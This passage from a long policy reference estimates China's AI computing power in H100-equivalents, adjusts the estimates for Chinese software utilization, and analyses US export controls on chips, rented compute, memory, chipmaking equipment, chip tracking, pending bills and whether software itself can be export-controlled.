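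The last step multiplies this by five. Corvino assumes that only 20 percent of all the chips China has acquired are working at any moment, because the rest are in transit, awaiting installation, held in reserve or idle between training runs:

558,000 ÷ 0.20 = 2.8 million

At 10 percent, the total would be 5.6 million, and at 30 percent it would be 1.9 million. The two ChinaTalk authors say they compared results only after finishing, but a calculation with such a wide range can't add much confidence to the first one. Corvino's figure of 558,000 may be more useful, since it suggests that many of China's chips weren't yet in use.

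Delays of this kind affect every country. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that only 12 to 16 million of the 20 million H100e sold worldwide by the end of 2025 were in operation. Comparing China's working chips with all the chips sold elsewhere would therefore overstate the gap.

### What an H100-equivalent leaves out

Epoch AI and ChinaTalk both calculate H100e by dividing a chip's peak rate for 8-bit numbers by the H100's, so the result doesn't depend on how well CANN uses the chip. Epoch AI warns that rated performance may not match real performance, and ChinaTalk says the quality of Huawei's chips and software will remain an open question until outsiders can test them.

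The unit also leaves out memory bandwidth, which can matter more than software. ChinaTalk counts the roughly 1.5 million H20s that China bought as 224,000 H100e. They equal about 1.8 million H100s in memory bandwidth, which is usually the limit in decode. A total in H100e is therefore much better suited to questions about training than about serving.

### Correcting the total for software

The correction applies to only one of the four sources:

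Adjusted total = legal imports + smuggled chips + rented capacity + (domestic chips × relative utilization)

Relative utilization is the share of peak capacity that Chinese chips turn into useful work, divided by the share that Nvidia chips achieve on the same kind of job. It should account for downtime as well as MFU. A value of 1 means the Chinese software stack is as good as CUDA at using its hardware, even if the hardware is slower. The adjusted total is the number of H100s that would do the same work at normal Nvidia utilization.

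Suppose domestic chips supply 30 percent of 2.8 million H100e and have a relative utilization of 0.6. The other 70 percent doesn't change, so the adjusted total is

2.8 million × (0.70 + 0.30 × 0.6) = 2.46 million

That is 12 percent lower. If domestic chips supplied 80 percent instead of 30 percent, the total would fall by 32 percent, to 1.90 million. The 30 percent share is close to ChinaTalk's figure of 32 percent, but the 80 percent share is only an illustration.

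| Relative utilization | Reduction with a 30% domestic share | With 50% | With 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 18% | 30% | 48% |
| 0.6 | 12% | 20% | 32% |
| 0.8 | 6% | 10% | 16% |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The value of 0.6 is also an assumption. Huawei's reported MFU for Pangu Ultra MoE was about four-fifths of the MFU of Nvidia's H100s on a similar model at 16-bit precision. In the small ForgeTrain training test, the value was 0.83 with standard frameworks and 0.91 with AI-written code. Meituan's run could imply a value from about 0.5 to 1, depending on whether the company counted dies or complete chips.

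These results mostly come from specialists, but the formula requires an average over all domestic chips, including chips owned by companies without kernel engineers and chips from makers whose software is less developed than Huawei's. Nobody has measured that average, and it could easily be below 0.6.

The correction is small compared with the other uncertainties. With ChinaTalk's figures and a relative utilization of 0.6, it removes about 360,000 H100e, while the range for rented capacity alone spans 1.2 million.

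### If Nvidia chips and rented capacity disappear

Software matters more when Chinese chips provide a larger share of China's computing power. The Institute for Progress estimates that remote access provides nearly a quarter of China's supply and smuggled chips another fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*. That leaves about 55 percent for domestic chips and legal imports. If legal imports are still around half a million H100 equivalents, domestic chips provide roughly 45 percent of the 4.6 million that the institute estimates China has in total.

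In October, the institute forecast that China would reach 8.8 million H100e in 2027, with about 65 percent of it on American-designed chips. It expected rented capacity to grow to 2.8 million, but the November rule on remote access came after the forecast and could shrink that capacity instead. The table uses a relative utilization of 0.6 throughout. Its last column gives the increase in useful output if Chinese software then caught up with CUDA.

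| Case | Total, H100e | Domestic share | Reduction for software | Gain from catching up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk, April 2026 | 2.8 million | 32% | 13% | 15% |
| Institute for Progress, October 2026 | 4.6 million | About 45%, inferred | 18% | 22% |
| Its forecast for 2027 | 8.8 million | 35% | 14% | 16% |
| The same forecast without rented capacity | 6.0 million | 51% | 21% | 26% |
| Mostly domestic chips | Any | 80%, illustrative | 32% | 47% |

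China could get a larger percentage gain from better software and still end up with less compute. Losing all rented capacity would remove 2.8 million H100e from the 2027 forecast. Software as good as CUDA would raise relative utilization from 0.6 to 1 and add 1.2 million, less than half of the loss.

An 80 percent domestic share is also some way off. ChinaTalk's count includes about 910,000 H100e of imported and smuggled chips, which will keep working for years. Domestic chips would have to reach 3.65 million H100e to make up 80 percent of the total, even with no rented capacity and no new Nvidia chips. If Chinese companies kept adding about 1.1 million a year, as they may have done in 2026, that would take until mid-2028. It would take longer if production slowed when Huawei's stockpile of foreign memory ran out.

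### Errors to avoid

The easiest mistake is to count software twice. Measured output, such as the 60 percent figure for the 910C, already reflects the effect of software, so an analyst who uses it to convert chips shouldn't also adjust for relative utilization.

Poor software changes the demand-side count in the opposite direction, by raising it. Corvino starts with the useful work that Chinese systems do, so if domestic chips do less work than their peak performance suggests, China must have more of them. With a 30 percent domestic share and a relative utilization of 0.6, his estimate of 2.8 million would rise to about 3.2 million, unless his assumptions about idle chips already cover some of the loss.

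Mixing number formats can double a result. An Ascend 950 does about 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which is half of an H100's 8-bit rate, but comparing it with the H100's 16-bit rate would make the two chips look equal. Inc. Russia (2026) reports that China's industry ministry has published a national total of 1,882 exaflops (an exaflop is a million trillion operations per second). That equals about 950,000 H100e if the figure refers to 8-bit operations, or 1.9 million if it refers to 16-bit operations. The second number is close to the 1.82 million that ChinaTalk counts inside China, but the match may be a coincidence, since the ministry may include machines that ChinaTalk doesn't.

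Comparing chips in the same number format can still mislead if one of them doesn't support that format for the job in question. The 910C's 8-bit rate is for integers, so it doesn't help a laboratory that trains in FP8. Tech Buzz China calculates that 16,000 910Cs match 5,000 to 5,500 Blackwell chips at 16-bit precision, or about three to one. For the newer 950 series, which does support FP8, it puts the ratio between 4.5 and 5.1 to one. An analyst who applied the 910C ratio to the 950 series would overestimate the newer chips by about half.

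A national total is also a poor measure of how much compute one laboratory can use. OpenAI alone had about 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate, while China's 2.8 million was divided among many companies, government bodies and foreign data centres. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that one of China's largest AI data centres has 81,000 H100e, less than 3 percent of China's total. Some chips also end up with companies that can't make good use of them. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) lists inefficient allocation of AI chips among the wasteful parts of Chinese industrial policy.

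A successful training run isn't evidence of plentiful chips either, because a shortage affects a whole AI industry more than any single run, as Heim also argues. Even if Meituan's 50,000 chips were complete 910Cs, they would amount to about 38,000 H100e, or 1.4 percent of ChinaTalk's total. The quality of Chinese models is an equally poor guide to China's compute. The Institute for Progress estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much computing power for training as China, yet the best Chinese models are only about six and a half months behind, partly because their developers train them on the output of stronger models.

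### How much new evidence should move an estimate

The effect of new evidence depends on which source it concerns. The table starts from an adjusted total of 2.48 million H100e, based on ChinaTalk's figures and a relative utilization of 0.6.

| New evidence | Change in H100e | Change in total |
|---|---|---|
| Independent tests put average relative utilization at 0.8 | +181,000 | +7% |
| A company with a tenth of the domestic chips goes from 0.6 to 0.9 | +27,000 | +1% |
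| Beijing admits the 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong | +600,000 | +24% |
| Cloud providers' records support King's lower bound | −356,000 | −14% |
| Court cases support Epoch AI's median for smuggling | +208,000 | +8% |

One laboratory's good results justify only a small change to estimates of China's compute. Tests by ordinary customers on several makers' chips would justify a larger one, because they would be better evidence of average performance. Allowing China to import the H200s would add more useful capacity than perfect software for every domestic chip, which would add the equivalent of about 360,000 H100s.

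A new smuggling case is harder to interpret. After American prosecutors accused several people of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers from the manufacturer Supermicro, ChinaTalk raised its median estimate for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e. If investigators detect a quarter of all smuggling, each newly discovered chip implies three others they missed. But a major discovery may also be a sign that investigators detect more than a quarter, in which case the estimate should rise by less.

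Analysts should check announced purchases against production before adding them to an estimate of China's compute. In September 2026, TechNode (2026) relayed a report that DeepSeek planned to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in Inner Mongolia and use them only for inference. At about 0.5 H100e each, 160,000 chips would have a peak capacity of about 80,000 H100e. An estimate that already includes everything Huawei produces shouldn't rise when those chips arrive, because the purchase only determines who gets them.

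If DeepSeek completes the pretraining of V5 on Ascend chips, estimates of the computing power that Chinese laboratories can use for frontier training could rise, even though the number of chips in China will be the same. An analyst who assumed that no Ascend chip could do such work would have counted only the 1.94 million H100e of imported, smuggled and rented chips. At a relative utilization of 0.6, Huawei's chips would add up to 420,000 H100e, an increase of about 22 percent. Anyone who believes Meituan's account of LongCat-2.0 should already have made most of that change.

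## What each export control still does once CUDA is not needed

The United States restricts the finished chips that Chinese companies can buy and the computing power they can rent abroad. It also restricts the machines, memory and manufacturing services that Chinese chipmakers need, and it discourages companies in other countries from using Huawei's chips. Dependence on CUDA strengthened the controls on buying and renting, because a laboratory without Nvidia chips couldn't run much of its existing code. This dependence didn't strengthen the controls on production, because the number of chips a factory can make without EUV machines doesn't depend on what software the chips run.

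### Finished chips

Nvidia designed the H20 to stay well below the TPP limit of 4,800, at about 2,400. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence anyway. It relented in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 percent of its H20 revenue from China.

The terms for the more powerful H200 appear in the Federal Register (2026) of 15 January. The Bureau of Industry and Security used to presume denial but now decides case by case on chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6.5 trillion bytes per second. The H200's TPP is about 15,800, the same as the H100's. Nvidia's B200, at 36,000, is far over the limit.

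An exporter has to certify that sales to China won't delay orders from American customers. Its shipments of a chip to China and Macau can't exceed half of what it ships for use in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment, and the buyer must screen anyone who will use the chips remotely. The United States also charges a 25 percent tariff when the chips enter the country on their way to China, according to Financial Express.

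The New York Times visited the listed address of New Matrix, a buyer approved after screening, and found an empty building, according to Cybernews' *Nvidia H200 chips approved for Chinese firms linked to sanctioned entities*. Corporate records tie New Matrix's owners to a private equity firm under American restrictions.

Far fewer H200s have reached Chinese data centres than the United States approved. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent had permission to buy more than 400,000 between them, according to a Reuters report cited by Cybernews. In July, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau, had told Congress that "very few" H200s had reached China or Hong Kong. A month later, ByteDance and Tencent had received about 10,000 each, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in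 Small Shipments* (2026). Several other companies had received similar numbers by November, when Nvidia stopped shipping.

*H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that most of each company's allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside the mainland. This is consistent with reports that roughly 600,000 H200s are waiting in Hong Kong. American export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so those chips need only Beijing's permission to enter the mainland.

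Nvidia's revenue is hard to reconcile with 600,000 chips in Hong Kong, however. In August it had put its revenue from Chinese data centres near zero. The $2.4 billion it reported for its latest quarter would buy 80,000 H200s at an assumed price of $30,000 each, enough for eight companies to get 10,000 each. At that price, 600,000 chips would have cost about $18 billion. Nvidia may not have booked those sales yet, other buyers may have sent the chips to Hong Kong, or the 600,000 figure may be too high.

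### How much of the ban's force came from CUDA

An Ascend 950DT has about half the peak 8-bit rate of an H200. If Chinese software gets 60 percent as much performance out of a chip as CUDA does, a laboratory needs 3.3 Ascend chips to replace one H200. If the software catches up completely, the laboratory needs 40 percent fewer, but it still needs two because the Ascend is a weaker chip.

But this assumes that the laboratory can buy the extra 950DTs. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 320,000 of them in 2026, and other customers want all of them. While Huawei is sold out, a laboratory that can't import an H200 can't buy 950DTs to replace it, so it loses all the computing power the H200 would have added, however good CANN is.

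The threat to cut off supplies later has lost more of its force. A laboratory that depended on CUDA might have had to rewrite its software in a hurry if Washington stopped sales. A laboratory with working Ascend code can keep its old Nvidia chips running and put new work on Huawei's, so a cutoff would slow its growth without halting its work.

Judging by prices, Chinese buyers still seem to value Nvidia's chips highly. In late October, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan in mainland China, about three times as much as a year earlier, according to The AZB's *600,000 Nvidia H200 Chips Await Shipment to China Amid Beijing’s Import Curbs*, citing Reuters. That is more than 750,000 yuan per H200, while Huawei was quoting about 250,000 for a 950DT card in September. Buyers were therefore paying about three times as much for an H200 as for a 950DT, for twice the peak computing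 rate. Part of the difference covers the rest of the server, the H200's larger memory and the middlemen's profit, so it doesn't measure the value of CUDA alone.

Beijing also seems to value Nvidia's chips more for training than for inference. The AZB cites a July report by The Information that Chinese officials would approve limited numbers of H200s for training, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in all, and wanted companies to use domestic chips for inference. The scarce Nvidia chips would then go to training, where CANN has a shorter record than it does in inference.

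The limits apply to each chip, so a company can still buy weaker ones in bulk. By October, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than three million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, at a total list price of over $35 billion, according to the same Reuters reporting. If each card has a TPP just under 4,800, three million of them would have a peak of about 900,000 H100e, as much as all the Ascends that Huawei is expected to make in 2026. The true figure could be much lower, and cards like these are poorly suited to large training runs because they lack fast links. But they run CUDA, and $35 billion is nearly three times Huawei's expected AI chip revenue for the year.

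### Rented computing power

The November 2026 rule covers Nvidia chips that Chinese companies use without buying them. Its main provision is section 744.24 of the Export Administration Regulations. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips are going to a data centre that will provide "a significant volume of computing power" to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo.

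The exporter must obtain information about how the data centre checks its customers, including who owns them, so it can't avoid the rule by not asking. If the data centre refuses to provide this information, the Bureau presumes that the exporter knew where the computing power was going.

The threshold is 12 million TPP. According to National Law Review, a data centre would exceed it with 758 H100s or H200s, or 334 B200s. Tencent's deal for 15,000 B200s in Japan comes to 540 million TPP, 45 times the threshold. At 40 percent MFU, 758 H100s would need about 13 months to do the computation for LongCat-2.0's pretraining, so the rule makes it hard to train a leading model on rented chips. Data centres that share work over a network count as one. A laboratory might stay within the rule by renting a few hundred chips at each of several unconnected sites, which would help it serve a model but not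 pretrain one.

Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) says the rule also covers computing power used to train or supply models for Chinese companies, so a laboratory can't avoid it by having a foreign firm rent the chips and do the training. But systems that only recommend products or content need no licence if the exporter reports the arrangement, which matters to companies such as ByteDance. National Law Review notes that the rule's text doesn't cover data centres inside the United States, because nobody has exported the chips in them.

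A second provision requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever will use them. The Bureau chose these countries because it considers the risk of smuggling there unusually high. Companies with an American headquarters or parent company are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that chips for the United Arab Emirates now need a licence unless every company involved is pre-approved.

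### Existing contracts and the dispute over legal authority

Data centres that already rented out more than the threshold to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or face "future export restrictions". WilmerHale notes that the rule doesn't identify which existing prohibition the licence would lift.

The Bureau also claims that some of these contracts were illegal from the start. It reads the 2023 rule as already requiring a licence when a Chinese company used more than half of a data centre's computing power, and it urges companies that had no licence to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls the Bureau's assertions about past deals "contestable". Many companies had relied on the Bureau's earlier guidance to the contrary.

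The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the government regulate exports, re-exports and transfers of items. When a company in Beijing rents time on a chip in Johor, the chip doesn't move. The Bureau of Industry and Security nevertheless says that a data centre makes a "transfer (in-country)" when it starts using its chips for a prohibited purpose, even if they never leave the building. But the Bureau had earlier backed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it power over remote access but that Congress hasn't passed. WilmerHale takes the Bureau's support for the bill as a sign that it thought existing law fell short.

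The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the rule's text to the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale reads this as a sign that the government was split over whether to issue the rule. If a court rejected the limits on renting, it would probably still leave in place the licence requirement for shipping new chips to these data centres, since shipping a chip abroad is clearly an export.

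Chinese laboratories rented chips abroad partly because they could run their CUDA code unchanged. As CANN improves, they can move more of that work to China, but only if they have chips there to run it on. ChinaTalk's November estimate of rented capacity for frontier training is about 1.2 million H100e, more than Huawei's expected output for all of 2026. If the Bureau refused every licence, better software would make it easier to move the work to China but would not replace most of the lost capacity.

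### Machines, memory and foundry services

Better Chinese software makes the controls on chip production more valuable to the United States, because when laboratories can get more work out of each Ascend chip, they lose more work for each one that Huawei can't make.

In the invented example from the start of this reference, the controls on chips leave Chinese laboratories with domestic chips that have a peak of 50,000 H100e, instead of Nvidia chips that do the work of 40,000 fully used H100s. Suppose that controls on machines and memory also keep domestic chipmakers from producing another 50,000 H100e. As better software gets more work out of each domestic chip, the effect of the controls on chips shrinks and the effect of the controls on machines and memory grows.

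| Useful output lost, in fully used H100s | At 25% utilization | At 40% utilization | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Because laboratories use domestic chips instead of Nvidia's | 27,500 | 20,000 | −27% |
| Because domestic chipmakers can't produce more | 12,500 | 20,000 | +60% |

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) tightened the rules on HBM and chip-making equipment together. Samsung reportedly shipped 7 million HBM stacks to China before the compliance deadline, which shows how much a gap in such a rule can let through. At eight stacks per chip, that is enough for about 875,000 Ascend 910Cs, or 670,000 H100 equivalents. If better software raises the chips' utilization from 25 to 40 percent, they will do 60 percent more work with the same memory.

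Software can also weaken the HBM control if it lets a chip do the same job with less memory. DeepSeek cut the cache that V4.1 Flash needs per token by about three-quarters, so a chip can serve more users at once from the same HBM. Huawei also saves HBM by using cheaper memory for prefill. These savings help mainly with serving, and the model's parameters still have to fit in memory.

The controls on chipmaking machines work more slowly. SMIC can keep using the equipment it already owns, so a ban on new machines mostly limits how fast it can expand. SMIC would also lose capacity if foreign suppliers stopped repairing the machines it has. The Match Act, a bill in Congress, would press American allies to restrict both sales and maintenance, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. Allied governments have a strong reason to resist,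 because the Dutch company ASML, which makes the machines that print chips, expects about 20 percent of its revenue this year to come from China.

A bill that the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) considered in April uses the term "key chokepoint" for the machines it covers. If officials left a machine named in the bill off their list, they would have to publish their reasoning and certify that the government had no information to the contrary. This requirement would make it harder for an administration to exempt a machine quietly.

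The November rule also tightened the controls on foundries. A foreign foundry used to have several ways to show that a large chip wasn't meant for data centres. According to another article in National Law Review (2026), the rule closed two of them for designers from China and many other countries, so those designers generally need American approval. The licence requirement now depends on who designed the chip and applies wherever the foundry sends it. Holland & Knight warns that designers in Israel will also have trouble unless they already have approval. Huawei had already lost legal access to TSMC, so the change matters most to smaller Chinese designers.

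### Using Ascend chips outside China

On 13 May 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security warned companies around the world that they might break American law by using Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C or 910D. The Bureau presumes that Huawei or its suppliers used American technology to design or make these chips without the licence they needed. General Prohibition 10, part of the export regulations, forbids anyone to buy, use, finance or service an item if they know of such a violation. The penalties include prison, fines and the loss of access to American exports.

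The Bureau's first announcement said that using Ascend chips anywhere in the world violated export controls. It soon softened this to a warning about the risk. China's commerce ministry responded that companies that helped enforce the measure could be breaking Chinese law, so a company with business in both countries could face penalties whether or not it complied.

Dependence on CUDA once made this guidance almost unnecessary, because few foreign companies wanted a chip that ran their code badly. As CANN improves, the guidance has more potential customers to deter. A data centre in Malaysia could now use DeepSeek's published serving code to run V4.1 Flash on Ascend 950s with far less work than Yu needed in July. The Bureau didn't name the 950, but the same reasoning would apply if SMIC made it with American machines.

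The chip shortage currently keeps most Ascends out of foreign data centres anyway, since Huawei can't meet demand in China. The guidance may even work against the other controls, because an Ascend that Huawei doesn't sell abroad stays in China, where it adds to the computing power of the laboratories the United States wants to limit.

### Tracking Nvidia's chips

The United States could also use export controls to learn where the chips it sells abroad are. The Chip Security Act would require location reporting for advanced chips sent abroad. The Commerce Department would choose the method, and might require chipmakers to arrange inspections, collect statements from buyers or build chips that can answer a signal.

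One common design for such a signal measures how long the chip takes to reply. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it can't be more than 1,500 kilometres away, because nothing travels faster than light. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip smuggled there would reply too late. The delay can't reveal exactly where the chip is, and a chip that isn't connected to the internet doesn't reply at all.

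In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and sponsor of the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing. In late November, Nvidia announced that it would require some foreign cloud companies to use its own tracking technology, The Standard reports.

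Other critics think the bill is too weak. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the bill provides for "periodic" inspections, which would give a smuggler time to move chips back before the inspectors arrive. The version Rehman examined, which a House committee passed in March, also gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement. Rehman has no legal background, but the objection to periodic inspections applies to any system that relies on inspections.

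Tracking covers only the chips that have a working tracker. The Institute for Progress forecasts that American-designed chips will provide about 65 percent of China's computing power in 2027, so even perfect tracking of them would miss the other 35 percent. If only half of those chips had a working tracker, tracking would cover about 33 percent of China's computing power. If domestic chips supplied 80 percent of the total, tracking could cover at most 20 percent.

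Tracking may also push laboratories away from Nvidia. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoors" in the H20, which Nvidia denied. Laboratories that might have accepted a tracker when they depended on CUDA have less reason to if they have good Ascend software and can get Ascend chips. Tracking should remain useful against smuggling, because smugglers deal in chips that buyers can't easily replace.

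### The bills before Congress

Three of the four pending bills were close to becoming law in early December 2026. On 3 December, Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval that congressional leaders needed to attach them to the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. Both chambers still had to pass the defence bill, as they have every year for half a century.

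| Bill | What it would do | Attached to the defence bill |
|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Give Congress more say over chip exports and bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months | Yes |
| Chip Security Act | Require chipmakers to verify where advanced chips are and report suspected smuggling | Yes |
| Match Act | Press allies to stop selling and maintaining chip-making equipment in China | Yes |
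| Remote Access Security Act | Give the Commerce Department power over rented computing | Not among the three |

The 18-month figure comes from *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). The ban would leave the case-by-case policy for H200s in place. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports that the White House added provisions on overseas data centres to the AI Overwatch Act. Depending on their final wording, these provisions could strengthen the legal basis for the November rule.

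Supporters want the three bills together because China can get computing power in several ways. Senator Elizabeth Warren summarized the bills as no chips for China, no chipmaking equipment for China, and a tag on every chip that leaves the country. The case for combining them gets stronger as CANN improves. A ban on Blackwells would do less if Huawei could buy enough chipmaking equipment and memory to expand production, because laboratories could now use the chips it made.

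Nvidia led the lobbying against a similar bill in 2025, the Gain AI Act, which would have given American customers priority in buying AI chips. It has since signalled that it might accept some limits. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators on 3 December that the most advanced chips should go to American companies. Chinese officials had warned in November that further limits would disrupt global supply chains, according to The Indian Express.

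A ban in law also weakens American bargaining power, because for 18 months the president cannot offer Beijing Blackwell sales in return for something else. It also makes American policy more predictable, which gives Chinese companies even less reason to wait for Nvidia.

### An agreement to limit AI training

The United States and China might one day agree to limit the largest AI training runs, for example by capping the computation in any single run. Each country would need to check that the other was complying. If Chinese laboratories could train only on Nvidia chips, Washington could use American sales records and tracking to tell roughly who was able to exceed the cap. Once they can train on Ascend chips, those records omit much of the relevant hardware.

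China would then have to declare its own chips and let inspectors check the declaration, perhaps by examining production records at SMIC and CXMT or visiting data centres. The United States would presumably have to open its data centres in return, including those that use Google's chips.

A count of Ascend chips would have to be very accurate to reveal a secret training run. At 30 percent MFU, about 5,700 Ascend 910Cs could repeat LongCat-2.0's pretraining in 90 days. That is less than 0.4 percent of the 1.5 million Ascends that Huawei is expected to make in 2026. At 10 percent MFU, the same run would take about 17,000 chips. Better software therefore makes a run easier to hide, because the run needs fewer chips and less electricity.

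Software also affects which limit is easier to check. Inspectors could check a limit on a data centre's total TPP from the number and type of its chips, without knowing how well CANN uses them. To check a limit on the amount of arithmetic performed, they would have to estimate utilization or read the operator's logs, and a laboratory that understated its utilization could do more training than it declared.

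Washington could offer to relax its controls in return for such an agreement. Beijing already turns away most H200s, so permission to buy more is worth little in a negotiation. HBM and chip-making machines would be worth much more to China, and their value rises as CANN improves. But if the agreement broke down, the United States couldn't take back the chips China had already made with them.

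## Whether software could be controlled as chips are

Since better software weakens the controls on finished chips, the United States might try to control the software too. It can only withhold American software that Chinese engineers use or build on, such as PyTorch, compilers and Nvidia's libraries, and help from the people who write it. It can't withhold CANN, because Huawei writes it in China.

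### Why chips are easier to control than code

Sastry, Heim and colleagues, in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), identify four properties that make chips governable. Large clusters are easy to detect, the owner of a chip can keep others from using it, computing power is easy to measure, and only a few firms make the most advanced chips. They rate computing power high on all four, but algorithms low on detection and exclusion and medium on measurement and concentration. By the same criteria, the parts of a software stack are about as hard to govern as algorithms.

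| Property | Advanced chips | PyTorch and other open code | CUDA's closed libraries | CANN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Large clusters need big buildings and a lot of power | Copies leave no trace | Nvidia can see downloads but not later copies | Copies leave no trace |
| Exclusion | Sellers and owners can refuse access | Anyone can download it | Nvidia can withhold new versions | Only Huawei or Beijing could withhold it |
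| Measurement | TPP | No accepted measure | No accepted measure | No accepted measure |
| Concentration | A few firms | Contributors in many countries | Nvidia | Mainly Huawei |

A large AI data centre can cost billions of dollars and cover several football fields, so satellites can usually find it. Software is much easier to hide, since a compiler fits on a memory stick. Sastry and colleagues note that even a government that has found a data centre can't tell from outside which AI models run there. It would have just as much trouble telling which kernels they use.

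Smuggling 1,000 H100s into China adds only the computing power of those chips, but a single copy of a kernel library can be duplicated for every compatible chip in the country. A control that stops 99 percent of chip shipments therefore still keeps out most of the computing power, while one that stops 99 percent of software downloads may have almost no effect.

Software is also harder to measure than chips. An official can calculate a chip's TPP from its data sheet, but no similar number describes a compiler. A rule could restrict kernels that reach more than a certain share of a chip's peak speed. But DeepSeek's matrix multiplication for the Ascend 950DT would then look more dangerous than Nvidia's own library on the faster H100, because it reportedly comes closer to its chip's peak. That share also changes with the size of the matrices.

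Some software does come from a single firm, as CUDA does from Nvidia. The United States could order Nvidia to stop supplying CUDA, but this would affect only laboratories that have Nvidia chips, because CUDA runs only on those. Clusters of Huawei's Ascend chips depend on Huawei's own software and on open projects that no one company controls, such as PyTorch. Meta handed PyTorch to a foundation in 2022, and Huawei joined that foundation a year later.

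### Does American law control CUDA?

The American export rules give each controlled product a code. Advanced chips are 3A090, and computers that contain them are 4A090. Separate entries cover software for designing or making this hardware. Base, a website that reproduces the control list, describes an entry for software "specially designed" for the "development" or "production" of 3A090 chips, and its *ECCN 4D090* describes a similar entry for the computers. According to Tech Policy Press' *Accelerating the Evolution of AI Export Controls*, the first chip rule in 2022 already restricted software used to manufacture these products.

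Neither entry mentions "use", a separate term in the rules that covers operating and maintaining a product. CUDA, kernel libraries and PyTorch help people use a chip that already exists, so on a plain reading these entries don't cover them.

The rules still restrict CUDA in other ways. NVIDIA's *EULA* (2026), the licence agreement that CUDA's users must accept, makes the software subject to American export law. Software without its own entry can usually go to an ordinary Chinese customer without a government licence, but it generally can't go to a company on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organizations that need a licence for American goods. The department added Huawei in 2019 and Zhipu, which develops the GLM models, in January 2025. Zhipu has kept releasing strong models since losing legal access to closed American software.

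Whether an item needs a licence also depends on what it is for. Mondaq's *Expanded Export Controls On Doing Business With China* explains that the 2022 rule requires a licence for any item covered by the export rules that is for a supercomputer in China. The rules define a supercomputer by its computing power within a limited space, so a dense cluster of H100s could qualify. A CUDA update for that cluster might then need a licence, even though the same update for a small office server wouldn't.

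Published software falls almost entirely outside the export rules. The exclusion, *§ 734.7 Published* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, covers software available "to the public without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Posting software on an open website is enough. PyTorch qualifies, and Huawei can legally download it because the Entity List restricts only items that fall under the rules. CUDA is free to download, but it probably doesn't count as published because Nvidia forbids users to distribute the toolkit by itself.

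The exclusion has two exceptions. The rules still cover published encryption software that doesn't meet certain conditions, and computer files that are ready to load into a machine that makes guns. The Bureau of Industry and Security could try to write a third exception for AI kernels, but it would have to define them without covering ordinary scientific software, much of which also consists of matrix multiplications.

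The November 2026 rule on remote access covers the restricted chips, the computers and "associated software and technology", according to Holland & Knight and National Law Review. The phrase most naturally refers to the existing entries for those products, which cover design and production software. If so, sending CUDA by itself to a data centre doesn't require a licence under this rule. The rule affects CUDA mainly by restricting the rented Nvidia chips that run it. The rule also removed the AI Diffusion Rule's unenforced control on the weights (trained parameters) of the most powerful models, which was the closest the United States had come to a general control on AI software.

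American law has made better use of software as a way to control hardware. Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* explains that a product made entirely abroad can fall under American rules because it was designed with American software. The United States used this principle to stop TSMC from making Huawei's chips. Officials enforcing such a rule can look for physical chips, which are much easier to find than copied files.

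The government can also restrict what Americans do. According to Mondaq, the 2022 rule prohibits Americans anywhere from supporting Chinese factories that make certain chips, even when the products involved fall outside the export rules. American engineers left some of those factories within days. No comparable ban covers kernels, so an American can help a Huawei programmer fix a bug in PyTorch on a public forum. Congress has allowed such limits on personal services only for a few purposes, mainly weapons of mass destruction and military intelligence. To restrict help with PyTorch, the Bureau would have to connect it to one of those purposes or ask for a new law.

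### Source code as speech

A ban on publishing source code could also violate the First Amendment of the US Constitution, which protects free speech. The main court cases are about encryption, which the government treated as a weapon under export rules until the 1990s.

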